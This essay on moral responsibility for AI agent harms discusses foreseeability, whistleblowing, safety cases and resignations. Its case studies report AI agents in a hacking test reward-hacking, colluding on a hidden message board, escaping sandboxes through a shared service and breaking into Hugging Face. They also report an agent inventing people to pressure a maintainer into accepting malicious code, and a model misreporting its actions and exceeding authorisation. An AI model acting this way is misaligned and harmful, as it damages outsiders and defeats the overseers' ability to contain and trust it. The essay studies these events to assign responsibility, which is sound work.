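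Someone who runs safety evaluations is clearly a covered employee. The researcher who wrote the reward in the server case might not be covered if her job was to make the agent better at repairs and safety was formally another team's work. Contractors who test models are not employees, so the definition excludes them. Even a covered employee could not rely on the catastrophic-risk provision to report a threat to one accounting firm's records. The list of people she may tell also does not include newspapers.

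California also has a more general law that protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal. But much careless engineering breaks no law, so reports of it are often not covered. These gaps also matter morally, because an employee who could lose her job for going to the authorities has a better excuse for not going than one the law protects.

### Companies act through people

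The main reply to the company view is that a company can act only through its employees, who are the ones who inspect a reward or close a network route. If the duty to do these things belonged only to the company, no particular person would have a reason to act. Ladd pointed out that one person's responsibility doesn't cancel another's, and the same is true of a company and its staff. The company should therefore give researchers time for testing, and they should use it to test.

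Executives are individuals too, so saying that "the company" rushed the server agent may protect the manager who approved the run as well as the researcher.

Good executives also depend on what their staff tell them. Kroll and colleagues recount that before the Challenger explosion, some people in the teams working on the shuttle knew that its rubber seals could fail. An AI company's board can't consider a danger if the only engineers who noticed it haven't reported it.

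This reply doesn't reduce the company's responsibility to that of its members. In *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a group can reach a judgment its members don't share, and that it makes sense to hold the group itself responsible. Suppose a company releases a model only if it meets three conditions, and three reviewers vote on each.

| | Tests found no serious flaw | Safeguards work | Monitoring would catch misuse | Would release the model |
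|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Reviewer C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the company releases a model that every reviewer would have held back. If the model then does harm, each reviewer may have judged carefully and voted honestly. The fault is in the procedure, and the company should answer for it and change it. An individual may also be at fault, such as an executive who knew the procedure could produce this result, but the case against the company doesn't depend on finding one.

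### Seniority, knowledge and the cost of refusing

If a company and its employees share responsibility, each employee's share may depend on their authority and seniority, as Ryan and colleagues suggest in discussing who should have ensured a good safety culture at Uber. Someone who sets deadlines should allow time for checks and ask whether anyone has done them. A junior engineer can't change the deadline, so it would be unfair to blame her for it.

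Knowledge doesn't always increase with seniority. In the server case, the colleague knew about the open route, and the manager apparently didn't. The colleague's lack of authority doesn't excuse his silence, and the manager's ignorance only partly excuses her, because she could have asked.

What a person risks by acting on a safety concern depends on what she does. The colleague risks almost nothing by asking the researcher what the agent gets points for. Putting a concern in writing may annoy a manager. Refusing to start a run could lose someone a promotion, and going to the authorities could end her career or, if her visa depends on her job, force her to leave the country. It is reasonable to expect people to sacrifice more when the danger is greater. A risk to many lives might justify giving up a job, but a small risk to one firm's records probably wouldn't. Losing a large bonus is also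 a sacrifice, but it excuses much less than having to leave the country.

Fear of dismissal is therefore a better excuse for not reporting a danger outside the company than for hiding it from colleagues. It could excuse the researcher for not warning the accounting firm herself after her manager had overruled her, but it would hardly excuse her for telling the manager that she had tested the reward when she hadn't. If the manager would have lost her own job for missing the deadline, some of the blame for the hurried approval shifts to the executives who set that deadline.

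## Whether harm can be foreseen when behaviour cannot be predicted

People can expect a kind of act from a system without being able to predict the particular act. This weakens the defence, open to both a company and its employees after an accident, that nobody could have known what the system would do. Matthias accepted that defence for the makers of learning systems, because they cannot predict exactly how such a system will behave. In the server case, nobody could have predicted that the agent would break into that accounting firm in that week, but the colleague could have expected that an agent with an open route to the internet might damage something at the other end of it. That was enough reason to close the route, which would have protected every firm.

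This is why the carmaker who knowingly sold faulty brakes could not excuse herself by saying she didn't know which ones would fail. *Black Boxes, Clear Duties* (Blog of the APA, 2025) applies the same reasoning to AI. Developers already know, for example, that chatbots confidently make things up and that models do badly when the world differs from their training data. Although developers can't tell when either will happen next, they know enough to watch for both.

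It is harder to decide how broadly to describe the kind of harm. Anyone can foresee that an AI system might do something harmful, but that description is too vague to be useful. If the description includes the victim's name and the date, nobody could have foreseen the harm. A sensible test is whether the description is specific enough to point to a precaution. "An agent may use its network access on machines that are not part of the test" passes, because an engineer who reads it would know to restrict that access.

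### One run in a thousand

An engineer can be sure that a kind of event will occur without knowing when. Suppose that one in every 1,000 runs of an agent ends in an unauthorised action, such as logging in to a stranger's server, and that nothing distinguishes the bad runs beforehand. The best prediction for any single run is that nothing will go wrong, and it will be right 99.9% of the time.

Suppose a company starts 10,000 independent runs, so what happens in one has no effect on the others. On average, ten of them (10,000 × 0.001) will end in an unauthorised action. The chance that none will is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.000045, so the chance of at least one is above 99.99%.

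What someone can foresee therefore depends on how many runs she starts. A customer who runs the agent once faces a 0.1% risk and could reasonably be surprised if it goes wrong, but the company that started all 10,000 runs could not reasonably be surprised that at least one did. The company can also lower the risk. If a safeguard cuts the rate to one run in 100,000, the chance of at least one unauthorised action in the 10,000 runs falls to about 10%.

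A real developer doesn't know in advance how often her agent will fail. If the true rate is one in 1,000 and she tries the agent 500 times, she has a 61% chance of seeing nothing wrong. She would need about 3,000 clean runs to rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence. An engineer can therefore truthfully say "it never did this in testing" about a system that was almost certain to do it after release.

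Whether the agents fail independently also matters. If they all share a flaw that only some situations trigger, the average may still be ten, but most batches of runs will contain no failures and a few will contain hundreds. If agents can pass discoveries to each other, one agent's success makes the others more likely to succeed, and the average rises.

*Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a current lawsuit over the American insurer UnitedHealth's use of a tool called nH Predict to refuse care. The lawsuit alleges that UnitedHealth knew 90% of the refusals were wrong but kept using the tool because fewer than 1% of patients would appeal. UnitedHealth denies this and says that human reviewers made all the decisions. If the allegation is true, it would be no defence that nobody could tell which refusals were wrong.

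### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether an agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The agent passes if it retrieves a hidden piece of data, the flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran them "under reduced safeguards" (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026), without the filters that block hacking in its products. The agents worked in sandboxes, closed environments with no direct internet connection, but they could fetch software from a shared internal service.

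The agents got out through that service. Between 11 and 13 July they entered parts of Hugging Face's production systems, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 20 July OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour: two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally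 impossible, and they cooperated to find a way to pass anyway.

OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to copy. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. Either way, this was reward hacking. The agents' written reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

### Who knew what by 11 July

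Reward hacking was already well known in the field. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI calls it a long-standing problem, cites its own work on it from a decade earlier, and accepts that all current frontier language models do it. Any researcher who ran ExploitGym could therefore expect some agents to cheat, but could not have inferred from this alone that they might attack another company.

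But OpenAI also had much more specific warnings, which its technical report sets out.

| 2026 | What the agents did | What staff noticed or decided |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | During training, one tried and failed to reach the internet through the shared service. Others began leaving each other notes there. | OpenAI describes no response at the time. |
| 26 May | Some reached the internet through the service. | Around this date, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access. |
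| 26–27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the service. | Responders traced an alert to the test and its message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. |
| 4–7 July | Heavy activity by agents made the service fail. | Responders discovered the takeover, took the service offline and blocked the routes they had found. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. |
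| 8–13 July | Agents got out again, by a different route, and attacked Hugging Face. | OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on 19 July. |

By 7 July, some people at OpenAI knew that agents taking this test had seized control of the service that was supposed to contain them. They did not know about the previously undiscovered flaw that the agents used next, and they could not have known that the target would be Hugging Face, but they had seen this kind of act more than once.

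The repairs of 5 and 6 July show why the distinction matters. Responders blocked the particular routes that agents had used, which would have been enough if the only danger were that agents would repeat the same act. An engineer who expected another act of the same kind would have assumed that the service had further flaws, and would have kept the agents away from it or put a second barrier behind it. OpenAI cut the research environment off from the service after the break-in, so it could have done so earlier, although this would have interrupted tests that needed the software.

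It is much less clear which individuals are at fault. OpenAI identifies people only by role. The on-call staff gave the advice of 27 June, but OpenAI doesn't say who approved the restart on 7 July or what that person had heard. It does say that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, although responders had found it a week earlier and another team had seen it in May. Each group could truthfully say that it lacked some of the facts.

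This is the problem of many hands again. It weakens the case for blaming any one of these people more than it weakens the case for blaming whoever was responsible for getting warnings to the right people. OpenAI may not have assigned that job clearly enough. Its planned changes include specifying which teams must take part in such a response and who may decide to stop an activity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats the episode as a series of warnings that the company missed or failed to act on, which is a fair description of the company but not necessarily of each employee.

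Nobody can be at fault for ignoring results they did not have in early July, and some of the results that now look damning came out only later. When OpenAI reviewed its training records, it found that cheating had become more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident, and that training had sometimes rewarded agents for tampering with their surroundings. It also found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Finally, it found that giving the agents the instructions and software it uses in its products could make them more than 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure around them.

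She might still be at fault for not looking. OpenAI was already monitoring the written reasoning of the agents its staff used for coding, but it had concentrated less on agents in research. It says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI improved its methods for finding this behaviour after it knew what to look for, so this is weaker evidence than it seems, but it does show that the basic technique was available.

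All this evidence about what staff knew comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues could not check it, because the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded the company's response and the earlier events in training. OpenAI has an interest in how people judge its staff, although much of what it admits is unflattering. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to ask whether misbehaviour of this sort emerged suddenly or came from particular training runs. The answer would matter for blame, because researchers could have measured a steady rise as it happened, but not a sudden jump.

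### The UK AI Security Institute's test

Less than a week after OpenAI disclosed the incident, something similar happened to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body whose job is to find such dangers. AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks on which agents try to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI made 122 runs with seven models, and in ten of those runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

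In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on someone being alert.

AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access, so they did not escape any containment. It had also switched off the developers' misuse filters and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that the task had no solution within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

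These numbers don't measure how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. Seventeen of the 19 actions came from nine of the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, or about one run in five. The other two came from one of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the actions belonged to one long effort by one agent. All the runs used the same challenge, and they were not independent, because later agents reused accounts and materials that an earlier one had left behind. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere, and it is unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real.

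The results are still enough to show that the behaviour is possible. Before the summer of 2026, a developer who gave an agent a hard task and open internet access might plausibly have said she never thought the agent would start deceiving strangers, but anyone who does the same now, with a comparable model and no filters, should have known that it could. Developers also need to explain why if they take none of the precautions that AISI published and was itself adopting: monitoring a test while it runs, checking that the task has a legitimate solution, and granting internet access only when someone has justified it.

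In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) treats such incidents as examples of a type of failure he had already named "genie behavior". Once a type of failure has a name and several documented cases, it is hard for a specialist to claim that she had never thought of it.

AISI's findings are much weaker evidence that a developer could have foreseen harm if the agent can only look up a customer's order and the developer has left the usual filters on. AISI saw no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests. The findings also don't count against someone who set up a similar test in the spring, before they were published.

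If learning about a danger removes an excuse, developers have a reason not to learn about it, or at least not to let outsiders document it. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in affected some of their judgments about drafting and redactions. The way to avoid rewarding ignorance is to ask what a developer would have found if she had made the checks that the known risks called for. By that test, a company that keeps no records of what its agents do is more open to blame than OpenAI, which kept records and published some of their contents.

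### Hilbert's five layers

Martin Hilbert, a professor of communication at the University of California, Davis, has proposed a way of organising these questions. In a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), he argues that being unable to predict every output does not erase responsibility for known kinds of failure. According to The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who’s to blame for a rogue AI*, he traces any harm back through five layers of human choice. The break-in at Hugging Face involved a choice at each of them:

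1. The objective is what the system should optimise. ExploitGym gave a pass for the flag, and in OpenAI's version nothing checked whether the agent had obtained it in the intended way.
2. Training and alignment include the data, design and feedback that shape behaviour. OpenAI trained the main model involved to be persistent and to work with other agents.
3. Deployment covers the purpose of the system, its permissions and its safeguards. OpenAI removed the filters and connected the agents to a shared service.
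4. The user's instructions come next. Here the users were OpenAI's own evaluators, and some of the tasks they set were impossible.
5. Ongoing care means watching for failures and responding to them. The decisions of 27 June and 7 July belong here.

Making one of these choices doesn't by itself make a person liable. At each layer, Hilbert asks whose decision it was, whether it caused foreseeable harm, and how to divide the responsibility. The second question includes whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger. Training a model to be persistent is useful for almost any long task, so it would be harsh to blame a researcher for that alone, but there was an obvious alternative to restarting the test with the same shared service behind it.

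Hilbert's framework is useful against the claim that a system acted "on its own". An article on AIhub similarly complains that people who cite a system's autonomy draw attention away from decisions about training, permissions and deployment. Hilbert's list helps an investigator identify what to examine in each case. It also covers later changes, so if someone else removes a model's safeguards, that choice is examined separately and the original developer isn't held responsible for everything.

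But it doesn't settle the main dispute. Matthias could agree that humans made choices at all five layers and still deny that they could foresee what would follow. The answer then depends on which failures count as known kinds, and Hilbert's three questions leave open how specific the knowledge has to be. Hilbert also accepts that the company often holds the evidence. He suggests that when foreseeable harm occurs, the company might have to show that it took adequate care.

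### Hindsight

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. This bias is a serious problem for the table of warnings above, because somebody compiled those events after the break-in by searching for things that led up to it. A large laboratory produces many oddities, and most lead to nothing.

The advice of 27 June, for example, looks reckless now but may have been reasonable at the time. ExploitGym's tasks require agents to hack, so a tool that looks for signs of hacking will probably raise alarms even when nothing is wrong. The staff on call may have dealt with many such alarms, though OpenAI gives no figure for how many turned out to be harmless. Their advice was understandable if hundreds had, but it is much harder to defend if this was the first alarm to involve a message board that nobody had authorised.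 OpenAI says only that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

One protection against this bias is to judge what was foreseeable by what people wrote down or did before they knew the outcome. By this test, reward hacking was clearly foreseeable, since OpenAI had published work on it years earlier. The events of 5 July were also recognisably serious at the time. Responders opened a security incident, recognised an administrator-level takeover and shut the service down, without needing to know about Hugging Face. The note-sharing in May meets the test only partly, because an internal team noticed some of it, but its importance depended on what agents later did with it.

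So hindsight bias weakens the case against the people on call in June more than the case against whoever restarted the tests in July.

### Warnings too general to act on

A defender of the engineers can also argue that they receive too many warnings, most of them too vague to be useful. Researchers have warned for years that AI systems may cheat, deceive people or escape control. If such general warnings were enough to make every later harm foreseeable, the makers of an AI system could never be excused because its behaviour was unexpected, and they would be responsible even for accidents that no particular precaution would have prevented.

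This is true of the vaguest warnings. "Models exploit flaws in their rewards" gives a researcher a reason to check her scoring, but not to worry about another company's servers. She also can't learn from such a warning how often runs go badly wrong. If one run in a million does, 10,000 runs carry a risk of about 1%, and reasonable people could accept that for a useful test if the worst likely damage were small.

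The warnings at OpenAI became more specific over the weeks, however. In early May a researcher could have known that agents cheat. By the end of May a team had seen them reach the internet without permission, and by 5 July responders knew that agents in a particular test had taken over a particular service, so they knew what to isolate. It would therefore be wrong to excuse the people who had the July findings on the ground that the warnings were vague, although that would be a fair excuse for someone who knew only the general problem.

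Fairly general warnings can also be useful if they sort systems by how much damage they could do. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, that borrows from medieval English law on dogs. A city's advice chatbot is like a Pomeranian, and a system that ranks emergency patients is like a pit bull, which calls for closer regulation. An owner can know that a dangerous dog needs a lead without knowing whom it will bite. An agent chosen for its skill at hacking, with its filters removed, clearly belongs in the more dangerous category.

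### The first case of a new kind

The most difficult objection is that some failures are the first of their kind. OpenAI calls the break-in the first known case of a group of agents attacking someone without authorisation. One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "an absolutely wild incident". If people who study such behaviour for a living found it extraordinary, it seems harsh to expect an engineer to have foreseen it. Weinstock also thinks agents may cause more and more harm in ways that people can't anticipate.

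The cooperation was new, and it mattered because a careful estimate of the danger from a single agent could have been far too low for the whole group. Someone who assumed that the agents were isolated would have thought of them roughly as the independent runs in the invented example, each with a small chance of doing limited damage. She would not have expected one agent to find a way into a company and hundreds of others to follow. Some agents even risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to gather information for the rest.

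But an accident can be new in one respect and familiar in others. The precaution that would have stopped one agent from using the shared service to leave its sandbox would also have stopped 700, so it doesn't matter for that precaution that nobody expected them to cooperate. Their unexpected cooperation is a better excuse for someone who took reasonable steps against a lone agent, only for a group to defeat them. It may also reduce the blame for the extent of the damage, since someone who knew only of a small risk did not knowingly take a large one.

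AISI had never seen an agent target real people with social engineering and did not anticipate that open internet access would lead to this, so it has a reasonable excuse for not expecting the invented identities. Its excuse for leaving access so open is weaker. It already set detailed restrictions on network access in all its other evaluations, and it admits that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to reconsider. The excuse would be much stronger if AISI had tightly restricted the agent's access and the agent had still harmed a stranger in a way that none of the restrictions addressed.

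## Whether technical safety work discharges a researcher's responsibility

If precautions can excuse a researcher, she needs to know which ones her work requires and whether they are ever enough. An obvious place to look is the *Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct* (2018) of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computing professionals. Gotterbarn chaired the task force that revised the code, and the code is close to his view that professionals owe a higher degree of care than plumbers do.

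Principle 2.5 asks professionals to evaluate systems thoroughly and analyse their risks. *ACM’s Code of Ethics Offers Updated Guidelines for Computing Professionals* notes that the principle calls for "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine learning. Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* quotes the principle's next sentence, which says that a system whose future risks nobody can reliably predict "requires frequent reassessment of risk as the system evolves in use", or else it "should not be deployed".

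This is almost the opposite of Matthias's argument. Under the Code, engineers who can't predict a system have more to do rather than an excuse, and if they can't do it, they should keep the system out of use. The 2018 Code deliberately changed this from the 1992 version, and Scientific American's *Computer Programmers Get New Tech Ethics Code* lists unintended consequences among the main differences between the two.

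The principle doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable after reassessment. It is also about deployment, whereas the server agent did its damage in training and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. A researcher who wants to follow it today has to apply it earlier than was probably intended.

The ACM intends its Code for anyone who uses computing technology "in an impactful way", not only for its members. A researcher who never joined may not feel bound by the Code, but the duty in principle 2.5 is little more than the ordinary care that a tradesperson, such as a plumber, owes.

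### What the work consists of

At a company that builds frontier models, the duty consists of a few tasks, including hazard analysis before the run. The team starts from a harm, such as damage to an outsider's machine, and works backwards to the combinations of conditions that could produce it. In the server case, this would have led the team to ask whether the agent could earn points by breaking things and whether it could reach anything outside.

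A dangerous-capability evaluation measures the worst a model can do when someone tries to get harmful behaviour from it, and an alignment evaluation measures what it tends to do when nobody has asked for harm. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three companies' policies, found that all three set conditions for halting development if safeguards were inadequate. It also found that they typically called for tests during training and both before and after deployment. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, which makes a good result less reassuring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI now recommends tracking how often this happens and setting a level that blocks further work.

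Monitoring covers what the evaluations missed. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the system that OpenAI expanded after the Hugging Face incident. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every fragment of text it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which read the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert suggests that an agent has crossed a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

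Under that rule, the on-call staff who let the ExploitGym run continue in June would probably have had to stop it unless they could show that nothing was wrong. The rule also makes their job fairer, because a tired engineer at night no longer has to justify an expensive interruption.

Principle 2.5 also requires professionals to report major risks to the appropriate people. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the AI blogger thezvi argues that companies should record an incident as soon as a model attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it. This seems sensible, since a blocked attempt gives the same warning as a successful one and does much less harm.

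After the technical work, the remaining task is stopping a training run, which most researchers have no authority to do. They can still owe an accurate account of what they found to the people who have that authority.

### Safety cases

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed bringing most of these tasks together in one document, called a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to safety-critical industries, and OpenAI draws comparisons with aviation and nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, so it isn't enough that nobody has found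 a problem.

A safety case for the server agent might have begun by claiming that the agent could not damage an outsider's machine. It could have argued that the environment had no route to the outside, and that the agent had nothing to gain from breaking a machine. Each argument would have needed evidence, such as a network scan or a test of the reward, and even a brief check would have shown that both were wrong.

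OpenAI proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability can bring behaviour that the last one didn't have. The Chinese journalist 卜 describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The training team writes the case, covering alignment training, containment and monitoring. Another employee looks for flaws in the case, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissent, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. The senior leader in charge of the run is accountable for the safety case, and this counts in performance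 reviews.

The dissent is probably the most useful part for an ordinary researcher, because it makes criticism somebody's job. But she can't stop the run herself. Thezvi would extend the veto to the board and to technical staff so that it doesn't rest with one level of management. That would help when the people who know about a problem are low in the hierarchy, as in the server case, but if hundreds of people had a veto, the company might never train a model.

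A safety case can also look rigorous but omit the hazard that matters, as AECL's safety analysis of the Therac-25 did. Outside review is one remedy. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six for four months to test claims such as "training did not incentivize subversion" (covertly working against the developers' intentions). Apollo will publish its conclusions, but it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but complains that they have less access than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

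### The pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's procedures would mean little if the company never stopped any work. In July, soon after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) reported several safety experts' view that the models involved might have crossed a line at which OpenAI's own policy required the company to pause their development. In August the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. In September it paused again, more broadly, after an agent in training got through a gap in the network restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

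OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but announced on 28 September that it would not. Its own staff ran the tests and its own leaders made the decision. The evidence came mostly from comparing the model with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The new model was less honest about which actions it had taken, and it more often went beyond what the user had authorised, sometimes turning to outside tools when this could be unsafe. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

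Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* explains that the model had improved in one respect, finishing complicated tasks instead of giving up early. An agent that pushes through obstacles is more likely to push through restrictions that people put there on purpose. Someone had to decide how to trade persistence off against safety, because test results could not settle that question.

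OpenAI's decision to hold back a model that misreported its own work is good evidence that alignment tests can stop a release. It is weaker evidence that the company would hold back a model that served customers well but endangered other people, because a model that misreports its work is a bad product, and Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business. The August pause is a better test of OpenAI's willingness to give something up, since the company said it caused significant costs and delays to research.

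### Does diligence excuse?

Suppose a researcher does everything on the list and her agent still harms someone. The argument from diligence is that she is not to blame, because nobody can fairly ask more of her than reasonable care. This seems right, although she may still owe the people harmed an explanation.

Reasonable care is hard to define. David Robinson helped to draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on the most serious risks, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models. He resigned, and wrote in October 2026 that the company was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". According to The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*, he wants safeguards closer to those in nuclear power and aviation. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. If Robinson is right, someone could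 have completed every task the company set for those launches and still have fallen short, because the company's standard was too low. A junior evaluator who knew of no better standard would have a fair excuse, but the people who chose the standard would not.

Careful testing also can't justify going ahead when the results give no good grounds for it. In Chiodo's ethics course for mathematicians, the first of ten "pillars" of responsible work is deciding whether to begin, and the technical checks come later. A team might run every test, learn that it can't predict what an agent will do on the open internet, and connect it anyway. The testing then counts against the team, because it shows that they knew about the risk.

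The people who did the checking may not be to blame for that decision. Months before the break-in at Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees told top executives by email that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries a New York Times report based partly on the messages, says executives told them the tests had to move quickly so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that no new security measures followed. OpenAI says it takes such concerns seriously. If the employees' account is accurate, they did the most useful thing they could, and their diligence excuses them but not the executives they warned.

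Perhaps they could have gone further, but employees have reason to worry about doing so. In early October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company says they broke its rules on sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports the researchers' warning that the dismissals could discourage others from speaking openly. Outsiders can't tell who is right about the reasons. Still, a colleague who believes the researchers' account will be more likely to stop at an internal email, and it would be harsh to blame her much for that.

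### Safety work as an offset

Many safety researchers work for companies that are also making their models more capable, and some do both kinds of work themselves. One defence is that they reduce the danger more than they add to it.

The main objection is that some safety methods have also increased the danger by making models more useful. The standard example is training a model on human ratings of its answers. Researchers worried about safety did much of the early work on this method, because a model that does what people want seemed safer than one that merely continues text. Such a model is also a much better product. OpenAI reported in 2022 that raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Later that year the company used the method for ChatGPT, which introduced language models to the general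 public and drew OpenAI's rivals into a race. A researcher who had counted her work on human ratings purely as a contribution to safety would have badly misjudged its overall effect.

If someone else would soon have found the method, as her defenders can argue, then she didn't really speed anything up. But someone else would also soon have supplied the safety benefits, so she can't discount the harm for this reason and still take full credit for the benefits.

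Safety work varies a lot in its commercial value. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, and few customers would pay extra for that. Customers do pay for models that have been taught to follow instructions. Even costly safeguards can speed up development indirectly, because a company without them might not dare to train its next model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company's new requirements slow down releases but give it "greater confidence to safely move forward". A researcher who builds those safeguards is therefore helping the company move forward, and whether this is good depends on whether the confidence is justified.

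A favorable sum may show that the researcher chose a worthwhile career, but it can't remove blame for a particular careless act. The accounting firm still lost its records, even though she protected other firms last year. Similarly, a surgeon who has saved a hundred patients is still to blame for carelessly injuring the next one.

### "Someone less careful would take my place"

A researcher who doubts that her safety work outweighs the rest may still think that leaving would make things worse. Bernard Williams discussed a similar case in his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against*. George, a chemist who badly needs work, could get a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man with no such scruples, who will probably pursue the research with more zeal. A utilitarian would tell George to take the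 job. Williams objected that this leaves out the special responsibility each of us has for what we do ourselves.

Even someone who cares only about outcomes needs to know, before she accepts the utilitarian's advice, how likely she is to be replaced, how careful her replacement would be, and whether the work could go ahead with nobody in her job. Suppose a training run carries a 2% risk of serious harm with a careful researcher on it, and a 3% risk with her less careful replacement. If her employer is certain to replace her, leaving raises the risk by one percentage point. If the chance of replacement is only 50%, and the run can't happen without someone in her job, leaving lowers the risk to 1.5% (0.5 × 3%). On that second assumption, staying and leaving are equally risky when the chance of replacement is two in three.

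The answer changes if the run would go ahead with her post empty. Suppose the risk is then 4% because nobody does her checks. In that case, leaving makes things worse whether or not the company replaces her. So the argument depends heavily on what her job is. If an engineer who makes models more capable leaves and nobody replaces her, the company's progress on capabilities slows a little, but if someone who tests safeguards leaves, the company may test them less.

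### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon had spent three years on pre-training research, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, when he announced on 8 September 2026 that he was resigning and leaving the industry. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". As Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he claimed that their safety work was inadequate under the pressure of the race, not that it was fake. He did not say that he had seen Anthropic cut corners, but he feared that it would have to, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*. He had been at Anthropic for four months and left before any of his shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from its success.

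Coxon's posts, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* gives in Turkish, also explain most fully why his colleagues stay. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not really taken in the danger. He thought that people at Anthropic had, but that they expected nobody else to act responsibly and concluded that they had to get there first. He considered this an arrogant gamble for a private company to take. In his view, people who join the race to make it safer need to be extraordinarily confident that no better course exists. He thought one did, because the rival companies could agree to slow down, perhaps with a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

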